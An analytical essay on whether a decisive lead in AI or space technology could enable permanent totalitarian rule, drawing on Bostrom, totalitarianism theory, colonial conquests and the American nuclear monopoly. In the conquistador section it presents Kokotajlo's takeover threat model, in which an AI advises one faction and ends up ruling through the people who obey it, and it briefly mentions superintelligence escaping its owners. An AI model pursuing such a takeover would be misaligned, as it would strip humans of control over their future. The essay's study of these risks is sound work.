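# Totalitarian rule through a decisive technological lead: the risk from advanced AI and space technology

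## Decisive advantage, totalitarian rule and the steps between them

A group with a large enough technological lead can dominate others who have no means of resisting. Some researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or space technology could give a state, a company or a small circle of people a greater lead than anyone has ever held, and that the holder could then rule everyone else totally and perhaps permanently. This fear combines claims about technology, war, politics and how long dictatorships can last. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another, so it helps to assess them separately.

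A technology is transformative if it changes economic and social life about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks; *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) narrows the comparison to tasks that matter economically. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think AGI could match or exceed the effects of the Industrial Revolution, and that superintelligence might follow soon after. Their reason is that there could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and each improved AI does that research faster. They also report the sceptics' reply that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement,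 production and everyday use before it changes anything.

### A decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis). The advantage is relative to what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. A state that could destroy every city on Earth but could not stop its rivals from doing the same would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

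The idea of a decisive strategic advantage is older than the term. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer successor. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces this argument from Good to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised it in the 1990s, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety who believed the process might take days or hours. Military planners had already faced a similar situation in the early Cold War, when some senior American officers favoured preventive war, meaning war started to stop a rival from becoming stronger, before the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, later described how an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to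 stop others from catching up.

The idea drew wider attention in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Mateusz notes that people who want the United States to win such a race rarely use Bostrom's term, though they mean much the same thing.

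In a guest comment published by KatjaGrace in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI probably would not produce so large a lead. New technologies usually diffuse, because the inventor gains more by selling them than by hoarding them, and because a small group does further research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, its output would be worth about $10 trillion, a modest share of the world's. This objection is strong for a small laboratory but weakens as budgets grow, since a project that spends $100 billion needs only a hundredfold improvement to reach the same output.

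Bostrom's case depends on how fast AI projects improve. Leading technical projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to KatjaGrace's summary of his chapter, and such a lead matters more when capability grows faster. If two projects follow the same path six months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. These rates are made up, but they show why a fast intelligence explosion could turn an ordinary head start into dominance. For the same reason, pimpale thinks a slower one, taking months or years as the training of today's language models suggests, makes a decisive advantage less likely. Spying and leaks also shrink the gap, while a government that takes over the leading project may widen it or narrow it.

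Some newer definitions add requirements to Bostrom's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires that the holder can sustain its position indefinitely. pimpale requires a plausible political will to use the advantage, arguing that a weapon its owner would never fire hardly counts. pimpale's example is a germ that kills 99% of humanity, which might tempt a terrorist group but which no democracy could use. Both additions are sensible for their purposes, but someone worried about tyranny needs to examine whether the holder would use its power, and whether that power would last, separately from whether it has a decisive advantage. Bostrom's definition allows this because it leaves both questions open.

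### A singleton need not be a tyranny

An actor that fully used a decisive advantage could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

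A singleton need not be oppressive. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine and a moral code that enforces itself once enough people follow it. A singleton could contain as much variety as a liberal state does, and one run by a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life. A singleton could also end arms races, which rival states cannot reliably do.

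When one state among many ruins itself, other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, and reformers at home can point to foreign success. Bostrom observes that none of these protections would operate inside a bad singleton. He adds that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. This possibility links his rather abstract concept to the much older literature on dictatorship.

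### What makes rule totalitarian

Totalitarianism is rule that tries to control all of social, economic and private life. The word originated in Fascist Italy in the 1920s and 1930s, and two works of the 1950s turned the concept into a theory. Brooker's *Non-Democratic Regimes* compares the two.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), recognised only two independent cases, Nazi Germany from 1938 and the Soviet Union after 1929. What set them apart, for her, was the aim of dominating every individual in every sphere of life and eventually the whole population of the Earth. Terror grew as these regimes became more secure. The secret police first destroyed real opponents, then people whom the ideology classed as enemies whatever they had done, and at last chose victims at random. Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *Totalitarian Dictatorship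 and Autocracy* (1956), gave a checklist that covers more regimes:

- an ideology
- a single party, usually under one leader
- a police force that rules by terror
- a monopoly of communications
- a monopoly of weapons
- a centrally directed economy

They noted that four of the six involve technology, which is one reason to expect new technology to change what such regimes can do.

Real regimes never matched the theory. Brooker writes that by the 1980s historical research had shown that control over people's minds in Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union was far from total. Local Nazi leaders could force townspeople to attend meetings and feign enthusiasm, but both sides largely understood that it was feigned. The definition therefore has to rest on what a regime attempts rather than how much it achieves. Better surveillance could greatly increase how much a regime achieves.

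Authoritarian rule is less ambitious. The political scientist Juan Linz distinguished it from totalitarianism on four points, set out in Linz and Stepan's *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*. An authoritarian regime tolerates limited pluralism, has a characteristic mentality but no elaborate guiding ideology, does not usually mobilise the population on a large scale, and has a leader or small ruling group whose power has vague but fairly predictable limits. Its rulers mainly want to keep political rivals from challenging them. An empire rules foreign peoples, and may leave their religion, families and local chiefs alone as long as they pay tribute.

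Mere dominance requires even less, and it can be hard to see. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, a future America in which people grow rich and still vote while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears. The oligarchs would have many of the tools to run most people's private lives but no interest in doing so, so this extreme concentration of power would not be totalitarian.

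### From a lead to lasting total rule

The full fear is a chain of five claims:

1. A lead arises that is large enough to matter.
2. The lead becomes control over rivals.
3. That control rests with a few people.
4. Those people choose total rule.
5. Nothing later removes them.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. A lead may never arise, because the technology spreads or progress slows before anyone is far ahead.

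A decisive technological lead may not be enough to subdue anyone. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was vastly stronger than its opponents and failed to get the political result it wanted. These cases offer limited reassurance, because Washington was constrained by what its voters would accept, and a ruler who does not care how many people die has options that it refused. Nuclear weapons are a more solid obstacle. An aggressor must destroy, block or be indifferent to its victim's second-strike capability, meaning the ability to strike back after a first attack. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Their own view is that humans guessing at this may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. If so, there is little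 basis for confidence that a deterrent would hold or that it would fail.

A state that controls its rivals might still be governed by parliament, courts and voters rather than by a few people. KatjaGrace points to Bostrom's distinction between how many people work on a project and how many control it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, to show how many workers a large undertaking has needed until now. Workers can leak, strike or refuse, and AI that replaces them removes that check regardless of the constitution.

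A small group in control might still not want total rule. It might be content with wealth, or have scruples, or prefer a tolerant singleton of the kind Bostrom describes. (Superintelligence might also escape its owners and become the ruler itself. Rendall and colleagues treat this as a separate danger of an AI race, and it could arise even if no human being wanted to be a tyrant.)

Finally, total rule might not last. Foreign enemies, resistance at home and the death of the leader have ended such regimes before, but the economist Bryan Caplan has argued that a totalitarian world government could escape these pressures. Lock-in means that an outcome, such as a regime or a set of values, has become extremely hard to reverse, though it need not last forever. In a passage quoted in an earlier version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls a regime's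 rule a "dark age", however terrible, if humanity still has its chances of a good future once the regime ends, but considers the loss permanent if almost all of those chances have gone.

### Why multiplying the links gives no estimate

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five claims has a 50% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/32, or about 3%.

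The calculation shows that an argument's conclusion can be unlikely even if every step is plausible. It does not show that the risk is 3%, and the 50% figures are only one reason for that.

The links are not independent. The correct formula multiplies the chance of a lead by the chance of control given a lead, then by the chance that few people hold that control given both, and so on. AI that could replace researchers, soldiers and policemen would make nearly all the steps easier at once. For example, if AI is equally likely to have or lack these powers, and each link has an 80% chance of holding if it has them and a 20% chance if it doesn't, then each link still has a 50% chance on average. But the chance of the whole chain is half of 0.8⁵ plus half of 0.2⁵, or about 16%, five times the earlier answer. Dependence can also lower the chance, because the more obvious it is that somebody is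 about to gain a decisive lead, the harder rivals will try to stop them.

The number of steps is also arbitrary. Splitting each of the five steps in two, and still giving each part a 50% probability, lowers the combined probability to about 0.1%, although nothing in the world has changed.

Published estimates have the same weakness. The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by Stephen Clare, multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone attempts it and a 5% chance that they succeed. The result is 0.3%, or about 1 in 330, over roughly the next century. David Althaus, a researcher on long-term risks, read a version that gave about 1 in 30,000. Clare calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says he is very unsure of the inputs, and the ninetyfold difference between versions supports that doubt.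 Caplan's guesses, quoted in the same article, show how much an estimate can depend on a single condition. He gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. This falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains.

A chain of steps that ends in world rule leaves out the possibility that a totalitarian or fanatical regime controls only part of humanity's future. Althaus agrees that total control is very unlikely, but thinks it considerably more likely, perhaps above 1%, that such a regime will hold a substantial part of that future.

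### Three routes and four questions

A would-be ruler can reach dominance by three main routes. The military route is to disarm rivals, defeat them, or threaten them credibly enough that they give in. On the economic route, one country or company produces so much more than everyone else that the others can neither compete with it nor do without it. On the third route, a small group seizes control of a powerful state from within. This group may not have to build a lead, because the state already has one. But as 80,000 Hours points out, no government today makes all the important decisions in the world, so a group that captured even the strongest one might still be far from ruling the world. Progress on one route can also help with another, since great wealth buys political influence and control of a government makes it easier to amass wealth.

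Whichever route is at issue, and whether the case lies in the sixteenth century or in the future, four questions separate a frightening lead from a dangerous one:

- **How large and lasting is the lead?** Its size matters only in comparison with what rivals have, and with how soon they can copy it, steal it or find a way round it.
- **How does it become control?** Somebody has to be able to say what the holder would do to make others obey, and why they could not retaliate or simply hold out.
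- **Who controls the holder?** This covers the law, but also the soldiers, engineers and officials whose cooperation the leaders need, and what those leaders want.
- **What could end it?** The candidates include foreign rivals, revolt, a struggle over the succession, and a change of heart among the rulers.

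## European conquest from Cortés to the East India Company

According to the economic historian Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Europeans held, or had once held, 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. Some of the largest conquests began with a few hundred soldiers, so they are an obvious test of whether a small force with a modest technological lead can subdue a large society.

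In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued against the view that anyone who takes over the world must first be stronger than the rest of it combined. He attributed that view to Paul Christiano, among others. The conquistadors of Spanish America began with a minuscule share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought each other. Their weapons and political cunning were better than their opponents', but in his opinion not that much better. He inferred that an AI could take over without miraculous weapons if it had an edge in military software, persuasion and strategy. It might start as an adviser to one human faction and end up ruling through the people who obeyed it.

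### Mexico, 1519–1521

Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way there, Cortés fought and then allied with Tlaxcala, a city-state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The historian Federico Navarrete (2021), in *La guerra según los indígenas conquistadores*, thinks the Tlaxcalans would have beaten Cortés if his men had not begun surprise attacks on civilians. According to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the Tlaxcalans then added 10,000 to 20,000 warriors, so Spaniards were a small minority of the army before it reached the capital.

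In the traditional story, which Kokotajlo follows, Cortés soon took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled the city through him for months. The historian Camilla Townsend doubts this in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), because the Spaniards depended on the city for every meal and Cortés contradicted himself about whether Moctezuma was a prisoner. Cortés also had a legal motive to exaggerate, because the Spanish king could annex land only if it was surrendered voluntarily or won in a just war. Townsend dates Moctezuma's capture to April 1520, when a larger Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés and he had nothing left to lose. Cortés defeated the newcomers and recruited them, but the city's people rose up and drove him out. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans died in the retreat.

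Cortés returned with a very different army. Ten ships had brought men, horses and powder, and in April 1521 he counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers. Some 75,000 local allies fought beside them. He also had 13 brigantines, small armed galleys that his allies had carried in pieces across rugged country to the lake. The brigantines sank the Aztecs' canoes, cut off the city's food and shelled its buildings. Smallpox had struck Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor, but the siege still took three months.

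### Peru, from 1532

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 167 men and no local allies. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother for the throne. Pizarro promised that he came in peace, arranged a meeting in the town of Cajamarca, and ambushed him. Pizarro's men defeated a bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and took Atahualpa alive. The Incas paid a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, but Pizarro executed him anyway.

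Hoffman attributes Pizarro's success mostly to horsemen with swords and lances and to his men's experience, since over half of them had probably fought Native Americans before. Pizarro presumably knew how Cortés had used a captive emperor, while Atahualpa had no comparable warning.

Cajamarca is the best single piece of evidence for Kokotajlo's argument, because so few men won without help. But after capturing the emperor, Pizarro still had to conquer the empire. He needed an alliance with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco, and then ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca. In 1536 Manco rebelled and besieged Cuzco with more than 100,000 men. The 190 Spaniards inside held out for a year with native help, while Manco's forces wiped out four columns of reinforcements elsewhere. The Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572, forty years after the ambush at Cajamarca.

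### India, from 1757

The English East India Company was a private trading company with shareholders, a royal charter from 1600 and the right to raise soldiers. It first attempted conquest in 1686, when it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India. The company lost and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

The East India Company's chance came after the Mughal Empire had broken into rival states. The French had shown what was possible in 1746, when about a thousand French soldiers and French-trained Indians beat an army of perhaps 10,000 near Madras. On 23 June 1757, at Plassey in Bengal, the Company's commander Robert Clive led about 3,000 men, more than two-thirds of them Indian, against roughly 50,000. The battle was closer to a coup than to a conquest, because Clive had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the opposing commanders, who kept his troops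 out of the fight. Bengal's leading bankers backed the plot. Fewer than thirty of the Company's soldiers died, and the Company put Mir Jafar on the throne.

The battle of Buxar in 1764 was a fairer test of strength. About 7,000 well-drilled Company soldiers, again mostly Indian, defeated the combined armies of three rulers. The next year the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, with a population of 20 million or more. The Company used the taxes to hire more Indian soldiers, who conquered more territory for it to tax. By the early nineteenth century its army had about 200,000 men.

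The Company's lead in weapons was small by then. Indian rulers bought or cast modern artillery and hired European officers, and the southern state of Mysore destroyed a Company force in 1780. The Company had a more reliable supply of money than its rivals. It drew on Bengal's revenue and credit from Indian bankers, and it paid its troops regularly. Britain's share of world output was also rising, though most of that rise came after the Company's early victories. The conquest took about ninety years, with Mysore falling in 1799, the Maratha states in 1818 and the Punjab in 1849.

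### Did disease or allies do most of the work?

The size of the forces matters a good deal to the argument.

| Battle | Europeans | Local troops on their side | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 904 | about 75,000 | 80,000–300,000 |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 167 | none | 5,000–6,000 |
| Plassey, 1757 | about 900 | about 2,100 | about 50,000 |
| Buxar, 1764 | about 850 | about 6,200 | about 40,000 |

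At Tenochtitlan only about one attacker in eighty was European, and the two sides may have been nearly equal in number. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies. Navarrete goes further and describes a Mesoamerican war in which a shifting coalition of independent forces pursued its own aims. In Texcoco, one of the empire's three leading cities, one branch of the ruling family used the Spaniards to dethrone another. When Cortés returned to Tlaxcala weakened in 1520, its rulers demanded better terms before they would feed him. One native lord conquered the Mixteca region under the Spanish king's flag with no Spaniards present.

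Hoffman and Townsend accept that the allies were indispensable, but they ask why anyone joined such a small band of foreigners. Hoffman answers that the Aztecs' enemies could not take Tenochtitlan by themselves. Spanish weapons could open a breach in the Aztec lines, and the allies had the numbers to exploit it. Townsend adds that the allies could see ships arriving with reinforcements. Many of them left after the Aztecs captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards during the siege. In Cortés's account they returned just after another ship had brought powder and crossbows. Fear played a part too, since Cortés burned the towns that refused him. The explanations from technology and from alliances are therefore compatible, because Spanish technology helped to produce the alliances.

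Disease is the other common objection to Kokotajlo. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts the deaths from smallpox in 1519–1520 at 5 to 8 million, but *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) discusses the historian Francis Brooks's claim that the epidemic was only "a mild attack of smallpox". In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac and helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited, but *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions whether it was smallpox.

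Kokotajlo at first conceded this point, adding the caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Part of his reply to critics such as Matthew Barnett was that if a small force can conquer a region 10,000 times its size, an epidemic that kills 90% of the region's people only reduces the ratio to 1,000, which is still astonishing. Barnett answered that a society that has lost nine people in ten has less than a tenth of its former strength, because nobody is left to give or carry out orders.

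Barnett is right about that hypothetical, but the timing in Mexico counts against disease as the main cause. Cortés had won over Tlaxcala before smallpox reached the capital. The disease killed his allies as well, and enough Aztec warriors survived to hold the city for three months. The epidemics of 1545 and 1576, which killed another 7 to 17 million people, came after the conquest. They may have helped Spain keep control of Mexico more than smallpox helped it gain control.

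Asia is an even clearer test, because people there had the same immunities as Europeans. Kokotajlo's third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand men. At Malacca his troops faced nearly twenty times their number. Still, a fortified port that ships can resupply is much easier to hold than an empire, so we can learn little from his success about how to rule one.

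Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors had few failures is too generous. The Spanish and Portuguese failed to conquer the kingdom of Ndongo in Angola, nomads on the American plains adopted horses and guns and fought on into the nineteenth century, and the East India Company lost its war of 1686. Centralised empires were often easier to take over than looser societies, because an invader who seized the leadership could use the existing tribute system.

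A narrower version of his argument still holds. A small force with better weapons can sometimes gain control of a large society if that society is already divided and the force can decide which side wins. It also helps if the newcomers' allies misjudge them. Carballo explains that Mesoamerican empires usually taxed defeated cities and otherwise left them alone, so the Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain imposed. The Mesoamericans also had far worse information than the Spaniards. In July 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the painter Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasures at an exhibition in Brussels, while the Aztecs still did not know what to call the invaders. Governments competing over AI know much more about one another than the Aztecs knew about Spain.

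### Where the lead came from and why it lasted

China invented gunpowder, and the Ottomans made excellent artillery in the early sixteenth century. To explain why Europe still pulled ahead, Hoffman treats its wars as a tournament, a contest in which rivals spend enormous sums for a prize that only some of them can win.

The logic is easiest to see with two rulers who compete for a prize worth P. They put in military effort z₁ and z₂, and the first ruler wins with probability z₁/(z₁ + z₂). Each unit of effort costs them c₁ and c₂, which depend on how hard it is politically to raise taxes, and keeping an army at all costs each of them a fixed amount b. If both fight, and each makes the best choice given what the other does, their total effort is

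P / (c₁ + c₂).

If the second ruler has the higher costs, he will fight only if

P > b(1 + c₂/c₁)².

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10. Two rulers with equal costs will both fight, because the prize exceeds the threshold of 40. If the second ruler's costs are three times the first's, the threshold rises to 160 and the second ruler won't fight. A lasting arms race therefore needs a valuable prize, taxes that are easy to raise, and well-matched rivals.

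In an interview for Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, Hoffman says that rulers learned to improve their weapons by trial and error in war, so those who fought and spent more had more chances to learn. For weapons to keep improving, rulers also had to fight with gunpowder, which could still be made much more effective, and be close enough to copy each other's advances. Europe met all these conditions for centuries. Eighteenth-century India had constant wars and rulers who quickly adopted new weapons, but most of the innovations still came from the West.

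Europe's military lead lasted because Europeans kept improving their weapons faster than others could catch up. Secrecy had little to do with it, since Europeans exported guns all over the world and taught Asian armies to use them, and Jesuit missionaries helped the Chinese emperor make better cannons. But the lead belonged to a group of hostile states, none of which could dominate the rest, so it produced several competing empires rather than a singleton.

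In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes the premise. He argues that European expeditions overseas lacked the innovations that transformed war in Europe. Before the Industrial Revolution, he says, Europeans expanded by winning local support and above all by deferring to powerful Asian and African states. The Company's humiliation by the Mughals fits this view well. Hoffman can reply that his "gunpowder technology" also covers ships, swords, training and administration, but if the term includes everything that helps to win a battle, his model is hard to prove wrong. Pizarro's horses and steel blades were old technology across much of Eurasia and owed little to an arms race in gunpowder. Hoffman's model explains armed ships and the later conquest of India better than it explains Pizarro's victory at Cajamarca.

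### What kind of rule followed

None of these conquests led to totalitarian rule. The Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and lived off tribute and forced labour. Their brutal demands kept the population from recovering, because survivors had to work far from home and could not feed their families. Spain also tried to replace the native religions, the closest it came to controlling people's inner lives. But in the 1570s there were only about 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry among 8 to 10 million Native Americans, so local people still handled most daily government. Tlaxcala kept some self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century.

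The Company wanted revenue, and at first it interfered little with religion or family life. But it kept collecting taxes through the Bengal famine of 1769–1770, in which a great many people died, perhaps millions.

### How the Company lost its power

The East India Company taxed millions of people and commanded its own army, which makes it an obvious precedent for worries about private power today, including that of SpaceX. But it had a lead over Indian states, never over Britain. Its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, and it depended on Parliament to renew its charter and on the Royal Navy. The Spanish conquerors had no lead over Spain either. The Crown sent a viceroy to govern Mexico in 1535, and when Pizarro's brother Gonzalo led a revolt in Peru, royal forces defeated and executed him in 1548.

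Parliament took control of the Company in stages. By 1772 the Company was close to bankruptcy, and the following year the government lent it £1.4 million in exchange for a say in how it ruled. An act of 1784 put the Company's political decisions under a board of ministers. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833, leaving a private corporation whose only work was to govern India on Britain's behalf.

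A revolt by its own soldiers ended the East India Company's rule in India. The Company had about five Indian soldiers for every European one, and in May 1857 troops at Meerut, near Delhi, mutinied. They had grievances over pay and status, and many believed that their new rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile both Hindus and Muslims. The revolt spread across northern India. British regiments suppressed it with the help of Indian troops who stayed loyal, many of them from the Punjab. In August 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown. Shareholders kept receiving dividends until the Company dissolved in 1874.

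## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

Unlike the East India Company, the United States in 1945 had no stronger government above it. It was the richest country in the world and the only one with the atomic bomb. It tested the first one on 16 July 1945, dropped two on Japan the next month, and kept its monopoly until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Yet during those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin, where American troops were stationed.

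### A small arsenal

The political scientist Paul Avey gives the size of the American stockpile in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of his book on nuclear monopolies.

| Year | Warheads | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Few of these bombs were ready for use. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one, and all the crews together could finish only two a day, so that year's fifty bombs would have taken 25 days. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them. These were B-29 bombers from the Second World War, which had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Half of the 303 runs missed by more than 10,100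 feet (nearly two miles), which is too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to be effective.

The crews often did not know where their targets were. By 1947 the Air Force had a list of about 4,000 industrial sites in the Soviet Union, but it could not locate many of them (Battle 2026, *Atomic Cowboys*). The United States had no spies inside the country and relied on interviews with former soldiers who had fought there. A 1947 war plan called Broiler required 34 bombs for 24 cities, and some crews would have had to fly one-way missions. The planners assumed they would have at least 100 bombs and had little way of knowing better, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the details of the stockpile secret even from most officers.

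The Soviet army had 175 divisions, while the Western powers could field about ten in Europe. American planners expected the Soviets to overrun the continent in six months or less. Their plan was in effect to fight the Second World War again, with atomic bombs added. Western troops would retreat to Britain and the Suez area, and bombers would wear down Soviet industry while the United States raised an army big enough to return.

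In 1949 a committee of six officers tested the assumption that bombing could win such a war. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It did not expect surrender. It thought most Soviet citizens would take the bombing as proof of their government's propaganda and fight harder. It also judged that the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would later slow it.

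These conclusions rested on optimistic assumptions. Harmon's committee, which reported on 12 May 1949, was told to assume that every bomb would reach its target area. It also assumed a typical miss of 3,000 feet, less than a third of the distance by which LeMay's crews had missed. The committee still called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible.

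### What the monopoly did to Soviet behaviour

Avey (2019) asks in *Tempting Fate* why states without nuclear weapons so often confront states that have them. One standard list has sixteen wars of this kind between 1945 and 2010, almost as many as the nineteen between states with no nuclear weapons. He argues that a nuclear strike has drawbacks for the attacker. It may destroy what the two sides are fighting over, harm allies, bring other countries into the war or encourage them to build bombs of their own. The benefits of a strike grow with the danger the attacker is in. A state without the bomb can therefore challenge a nuclear power as long as it keeps that danger low enough for the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits.

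A non-nuclear state with a strong army therefore has to be more careful than one with a weak army, because only a strong opponent can frighten a nuclear power into using the bomb. Avey predicts that wars under a nuclear monopoly will mostly be between the nuclear power and a much weaker country, and will not threaten the nuclear power's survival.

Avey tests this on four disputes: the Soviet Union against the United States up to 1949, China against the United States from 1949 to 1964, Egypt against Israel from 1967 to 1979, and Iraq against the United States from 1979 to 2003. In three of them the nuclear power had only a small arsenal, which an opponent might have been tempted to ignore. Both nuclear powers were democracies, so these cases should have shown it if moral norms alone explained why their opponents felt safe. In each case the weaker side could have avoided a major conflict. Because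 Avey leaves out countries that were too frightened to start a dispute, he can show how the bomb shaped confrontations but not how many it prevented.

The Soviet Union was the strong kind of opponent, and it behaved as the theory predicts. Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan and accepted Truman's refusal. He withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 after the Iranians took the matter to the United Nations, and he dropped his demands on Turkey. He posed a more serious challenge in Berlin. The Western powers were about to create a West German state, which he regarded as a grave threat, and on 24 June 1948 he cut the land and water routes to their sectors of the city.

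The blockade was much gentler than it could have been. Soviet forces did not jam the radar that guided the American and British airlift, and Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air routes. West Berliners could still buy food and coal from the Soviet zone. The Soviet army in Germany made no preparations to attack. After the airlift succeeded, Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of a West German state.

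Avey has good evidence that Soviet leaders feared the bomb. Andrei Gromyko, a senior diplomat, recalled that the General Staff worried about what even 10 to 15 bombs could do to Soviet cities. Six days into the Berlin blockade, the Politburo approved new air defences, chiefly for Moscow. But Avey found little direct evidence that Stalin's circle considered a possible American nuclear response when planning the blockade, whereas for Iraq he had records of Saddam Hussein's private discussions of American nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had also just been through a ruinous war, and would have had reason to avoid another even without the bomb.

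Avey agrees with the historian David Holloway that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force but less willing to compromise. In September 1945 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, reportedly joked to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov kept stalling. Molotov took a hard line at that meeting to show that the bomb did not intimidate him.

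### The Baruch Plan

The United States could trade its monopoly for a system that would stop anyone from having the bomb. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could do only safe work, such as medical research, on their own. Any national plant for enriching uranium would therefore be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. If a country seized the authority's plants on its territory, the others would have perhaps a year's warning before it could build a bomb.

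Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it stricter. In his speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, he called for swift and certain punishment of any country that illegally possessed a bomb, separated bomb material, seized the authority's property or obstructed its work. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect violators, though they would keep it for all other matters. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

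Gromyko replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Every country would first sign a treaty banning the bomb and destroy its stocks within three months, and arrangements for enforcement would follow. The Soviet Union would not accept any limit on the veto. On 30 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and by 1948 the talks were deadlocked.

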